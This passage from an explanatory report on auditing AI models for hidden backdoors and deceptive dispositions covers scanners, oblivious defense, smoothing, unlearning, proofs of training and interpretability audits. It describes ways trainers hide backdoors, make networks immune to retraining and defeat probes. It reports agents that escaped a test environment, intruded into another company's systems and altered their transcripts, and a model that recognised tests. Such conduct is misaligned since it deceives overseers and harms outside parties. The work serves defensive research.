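The closest test of transfer uses a behavior from commercial training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have the information. The researchers asked 90 questions and checked the answers against facts from an uncensored model.

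Some methods transferred well. When a censored model judged its own answer as if another model had written it, it was nearly as accurate as the uncensored one. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well in the smaller model and worse in the larger one. *Telling FIBS* later used the same questions on six models and reported an AUROC of at least 98% for all but the smallest. Fine-tuning the smaller model on general examples of honesty raised the share of facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%.

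Other methods that had worked on planted behaviors did not work here, so success on planted behaviors did not reliably predict which tools would help. Having the model continue the user's side of the conversation, a version of one of the best tools in *AuditBench*, made its answers less honest than asking it directly. Casademunt and colleagues also found no evidence that sparse autoencoders helped, although these had been useful in the game by Marks and colleagues. The tasks do differ, since an *AuditBench* agent has to discover an unknown behavior, while here the researchers knew the behavior and wanted the suppressed facts.

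Censorship is an imperfect stand-in for a deceptive disposition. The developers wanted the censorship, the sensitive topics are well known, and the models censor themselves whether or not anyone is testing them.

A better test would need a model known to have a deceptive disposition that nobody trained into it. Cooney and colleagues point out that identifying one is circular, because to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already be able to detect the lie in at least one setting, such as the model's written reasoning. The test examples will therefore leave out any disposition that no existing method can reveal.

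## What auditors can do when detection is not guaranteed

When no test can rule out a hidden behavior, someone still has to decide whether to use the network, and an imperfect scan can inform that decision. The auditor may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, or to keep the trainer from planting one.

### What a scan result is worth

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which reconstructs triggers from leaked text, detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is still about 21%, because a scanner with that rate would correctly clear all 13 with probability (1 − 0.21)^13, or about 5%.

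Suppose that 1% of the models in a repository have a backdoor of this kind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model has one is

(0.01 × 0.88) / (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × f).

The table gives this probability for several values of f, along with the probability that a model has a backdoor even though the scanner passed it.

| False alarm rate | Flagged model has a backdoor | Passed model has a backdoor |
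|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 47% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.13% |
| 21% | 4% | 0.15% |

After a positive result, the probability of a backdoor could therefore be anywhere from 4% to nearly 100%. To show that the false alarm rate is below 1%, the auditor would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Even at a rate of 1%, a flagged model would be slightly more likely to be clean than backdoored. After a negative result, the probability of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.12%, and this figure hardly depends on the false alarm rate. The detection rate is also uncertain, since 36 detections out of 41 are compatible with a true rate as low as 76%, but even at that rate the probability after a negative result would be only about 0.24%.

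A positive result is more useful in practice than the table suggests, because the scanner also supplies a candidate trigger, which the auditor can try on many more prompts to see what the model does. A negative result gives the auditor nothing to follow up. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind draws a similar distinction for interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. He is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

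None of these figures applies to a trainer who tried to hide the backdoor. The 88% comes from backdoors that researchers planted by ordinary fine-tuning, mostly with the trigger in half of the training examples. If a trainer can bring the scanner's detection rate down to its false alarm rate, the probability of a backdoor stays at 1% whether the scanner flags the model or passes it.

A real repository might contain both kinds of backdoor. Suppose half come from careless trainers and half from trainers whose backdoors the scanner never catches. If the scanner raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.6%, and nearly nine in ten of the backdoors it misses are the well-hidden ones. We can't do this calculation for a deceptive disposition that arose in training, because nobody knows the base rate or how often the scanner would detect one.

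### Getting the right answer from an untrusted network

The 2024 work on oblivious defense by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that, for some tasks, backdoors can be removed without being detected. One of the researchers behind the 2022 undetectability proofs, Or Zamir, compared this approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

It relies on random self-reducibility, which means the answer for any input can be computed from the answers for random inputs. The earlier example of an unreliable adding program worked this way. A backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect the random ones, even if it affects the input the user cares about.

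Vafa gives a more general example in his lecture slides. Suppose that the correct answer f(x) is a polynomial of degree d in the entries of x, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime number. To find f(x*), the user does the following:

1. Pick a random vector b and compute the d + 1 points x* + b, x* + 2b, and so on, up to x* + (d + 1)b.
2. Ask the network for its answer at each point.
3. Find the polynomial in one variable that passes through these answers, and extend it back to zero, where its value is f(x*).

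For a polynomial of degree 2, the last step is

f(x*) = 3f(x* + b) − 3f(x* + 2b) + f(x* + 3b).

Taken alone, each of the three points is a uniformly random input, so the network is very unlikely to receive x*. If the network is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three answers are right at least two thirds of the time. The user repeats the procedure with new values of b and takes the most common result.

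Evenly spaced points don't work with real-valued inputs, because some may fall outside the range of normal inputs and the rest may be unusual. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, nearly all the volume is close to the surface. A point chosen uniformly along a radius has a 50% chance of being less than halfway from the center to the surface, but a point chosen uniformly from the whole ball has a 1 in 2^100 chance. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore space the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a typical input.

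This method loses precision because the points are usually far from x*, and extending the line to x* magnifies small errors. For a linear function with n inputs, the network's answers must nearly always be within δ/(20n) of the truth to guarantee a final answer within δ. With 100 inputs, the network must therefore be 2,000 times more precise than the final answer is guaranteed to be. For polynomials of degree d, the factor grows roughly as (nd²)^d, which is about 700 million for a cubic with 100 inputs. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin δ. A refined version for linear functions removes any systematic bias, provided that the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

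Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a result for certain yes/no functions of n bits, including decision trees of depth up to log n. Each of these functions is a weighted sum of parities in which no weight is very small. A parity indicates whether some subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. The user queries the suspect network to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from clean data. This produces a complete new model, drawn from almost the same distribution whether or not the original had a backdoor.

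In each case, the defense must require fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could train one instead. The basic linear method needs no labeled examples, while learning a linear function from scratch needs at least about n.

The guarantees hold only if the network is accurate on average, the inputs are spread evenly over a known region, and the true answers are close to a function of the right type. The user can check the network's average accuracy with a modest random sample, but generally has to assume that the true answers are close to the right type of function. Vafa lists it as an open question whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense. Nobody knows how to turn one request for code into several random requests whose answers combine into the right program, so oblivious defense doesn't yet help with language models.

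### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing, the averaging over noisy copies of an input mentioned earlier, makes weaker assumptions about the task. The user adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every entry and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a fraction p of all noisy copies gets that answer, with p above one half, then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer to every input within a distance of

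R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value with a fraction p of the standard normal distribution below it. If σ is 0.5 and p is 99%, R is about 1.16, so a trigger that moves the input by less than that can't change the answer.

The user must choose σ for the largest trigger expected, and a large trigger requires a lot of noise. The Fourier backdoor with a million inputs could move an input by a total distance of 20. To cover that distance with p at 99%, σ would have to be about 8.6 in each entry. If the entries are normally around 1 in size, the noise would drown them out.

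The theorem also guarantees only that the answer is constant near the input, not that it is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a trainer who wants a wrong answer on a particular input can corrupt the model's answers in the whole neighborhood around it without noticeably lowering average accuracy. The noisy copies will then agree on the wrong answer. Oblivious defense avoids this by querying points from the whole range of inputs.

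### Training the backdoor away

The most common way to try to remove a backdoor is to keep training the network on clean data, but the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can make any network of the kind they studied completely resistant to gradient descent, the standard training method, which reduces error by making repeated small changes to the weights.

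The trainer combines three copies of the network into one that outputs their majority vote. A small change to one weight can affect only one copy, so the other two keep the output the same. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and training doesn't change any weights.

This rules out a general guarantee that more training removes backdoors, but an auditor who can read the weights could easily counter the construction. Training that changes nothing is suspicious, and the auditor could separate one of the three copies and train that copy instead.

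Many methods for removing backdoors from language models blend the suspect model's weights with those of clean models, so the auditor needs a compatible model they already trust. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't blend in a clean model. They train the suspect model on new auxiliary data together with ordinary examples, then make it unlearn the auxiliary data. They found that this also removes the original backdoor, even though the method never uses the trigger or the harmful response. Afterwards, triggers worked about 1% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs was about 99%.

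The complete procedure still depends partly on detection, because it treats only models that fail a test. The test compares how well the suspect model and a clean model already fit a new, artificial backdoor, so the auditor needs a clean model. An auditor could skip the test and treat every model.

A larger difficulty is knowing whether the treatment worked. Rachapudi and colleagues could measure the 1% because they had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning and knew the triggers. An auditor facing an unknown backdoor can't make that measurement, and the result doesn't show that the method would remove a backdoor that a trainer designed to survive it. *BackFlush* is also designed to preserve watermarks, which owners plant to recognize their models. A watermark is itself a conditional behavior, so a trainer might try to build a backdoor that survives in the same way.

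### Controlling how the network is made

A buyer can rule out backdoors that depend on biased random weights by supplying the random numbers. The trainer should commit to the code and data before seeing the random seed, because otherwise the trainer could adapt them to the seed. In those constructions the random first layer stays fixed during training, so the buyer could regenerate it from the seed with little computation and check that it matches. That check doesn't cover the rest of the network.

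Checking the rest requires evidence that the trainer ran the agreed program. The buyer could repeat the training, but that would take as much computation as the original run. Vafa describes an alternative in which the trainer supplies a SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was carried out correctly. A zero-knowledge version reveals nothing else about the computation, so the trainer could keep trade secrets. If the training data is private to the buyer, the two parties could instead train the network jointly under encryption.

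Such proofs would rule out every backdoor that requires the trainer to depart from the agreed program, even if no one could detect it afterwards. But they require a lot of computation, and in April 2026 Vafa said researchers still had a long way to go before these methods would be practical for large models.

Even a perfect proof of training wouldn't prevent data poisoning, because cryptography can force a participant to follow a protocol but can't stop them from choosing dishonest inputs. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. A trainer who included such documents and then followed the program could still produce a valid proof. The proof also wouldn't rule out a deceptive disposition that nobody planted, since it would only confirm that training ran as described.

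A developer can also keep intermediate versions of the network, called checkpoints. At 16 bits per weight, a hundred checkpoints take up 1.6 terabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 200 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Storing them costs little compared with training, but a checkpoint helps only if it predates the behavior. A method called POTS fine-tunes checkpoints on clean data and looks for unusual drift in the weights. Rachapudi and colleagues criticize it for treating poison that was present early on as normal.

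Keeping the training data has a similar weakness, because it is difficult to find 250 strange documents in a huge collection without knowing what makes them strange. But an auditor who suspects a particular trigger can search the text to check whether it was in the data and where it came from.

Records of how people used the model become useful after an attack. Kaneko notes that blocking known triggers doesn't stop an attacker who can generate new ones. But if investigators recover enough triggered inputs, they can reconstruct the rule behind them and block new triggers too. This works if the rule entered the network only through poisoned labels and the attacker did not tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

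Investigators also need to be able to run the model. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the inquiry into a July incident in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The agents had researched ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Without access to the model, nobody could check the transcripts against its activations.

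### How developers use interpretability in audits

The most relevant published case is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Henry recounts, the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then identified directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and steered the activations away from them. The model then said this less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though under most settings the rate was between 0% and 5%. Steering in random directions had neither effect.

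The researchers changed the condition inside the network, which avoids the problem of building a test that a model takes to be real. The result doesn't show that the model was scheming. Anthropic thinks recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the worst rate was below its predecessor's rate of roughly 11%. But the ordinary test's figure of zero was too reassuring. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names this work as an influence on his team's direction.

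Newer tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model apparently represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

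The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but it does not directly require them to be true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. A plausible but wrong description could mislead an auditor who relied on it alone, without such checks.

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team was prioritizing safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously aimed for a complete account of how networks work. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more.

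Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents after the fact. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from fully reverse-engineering networks and toward problems where researchers can measure progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

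Developers can still benefit from an unreliable tool if it fails in different cases from their other tools. Two methods that miss 12% and 50% of hidden behaviors will together miss only 6% if their failures are independent. But if both look for memorized training data, a trainer who prevents memorization defeats both, and the second method adds little. Trainers may also be able to defeat probes. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero using either access to the probe or control over training, and a trainer planting a backdoor has that control by definition.

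Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment that shows up everywhere, partly because of what the company's alignment assessment found. For unknown misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The company also relies on safeguards that don't require finding the misalignment beforehand, such as monitoring how its staff use the models and restricting what the models can access. The report acknowledges that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.
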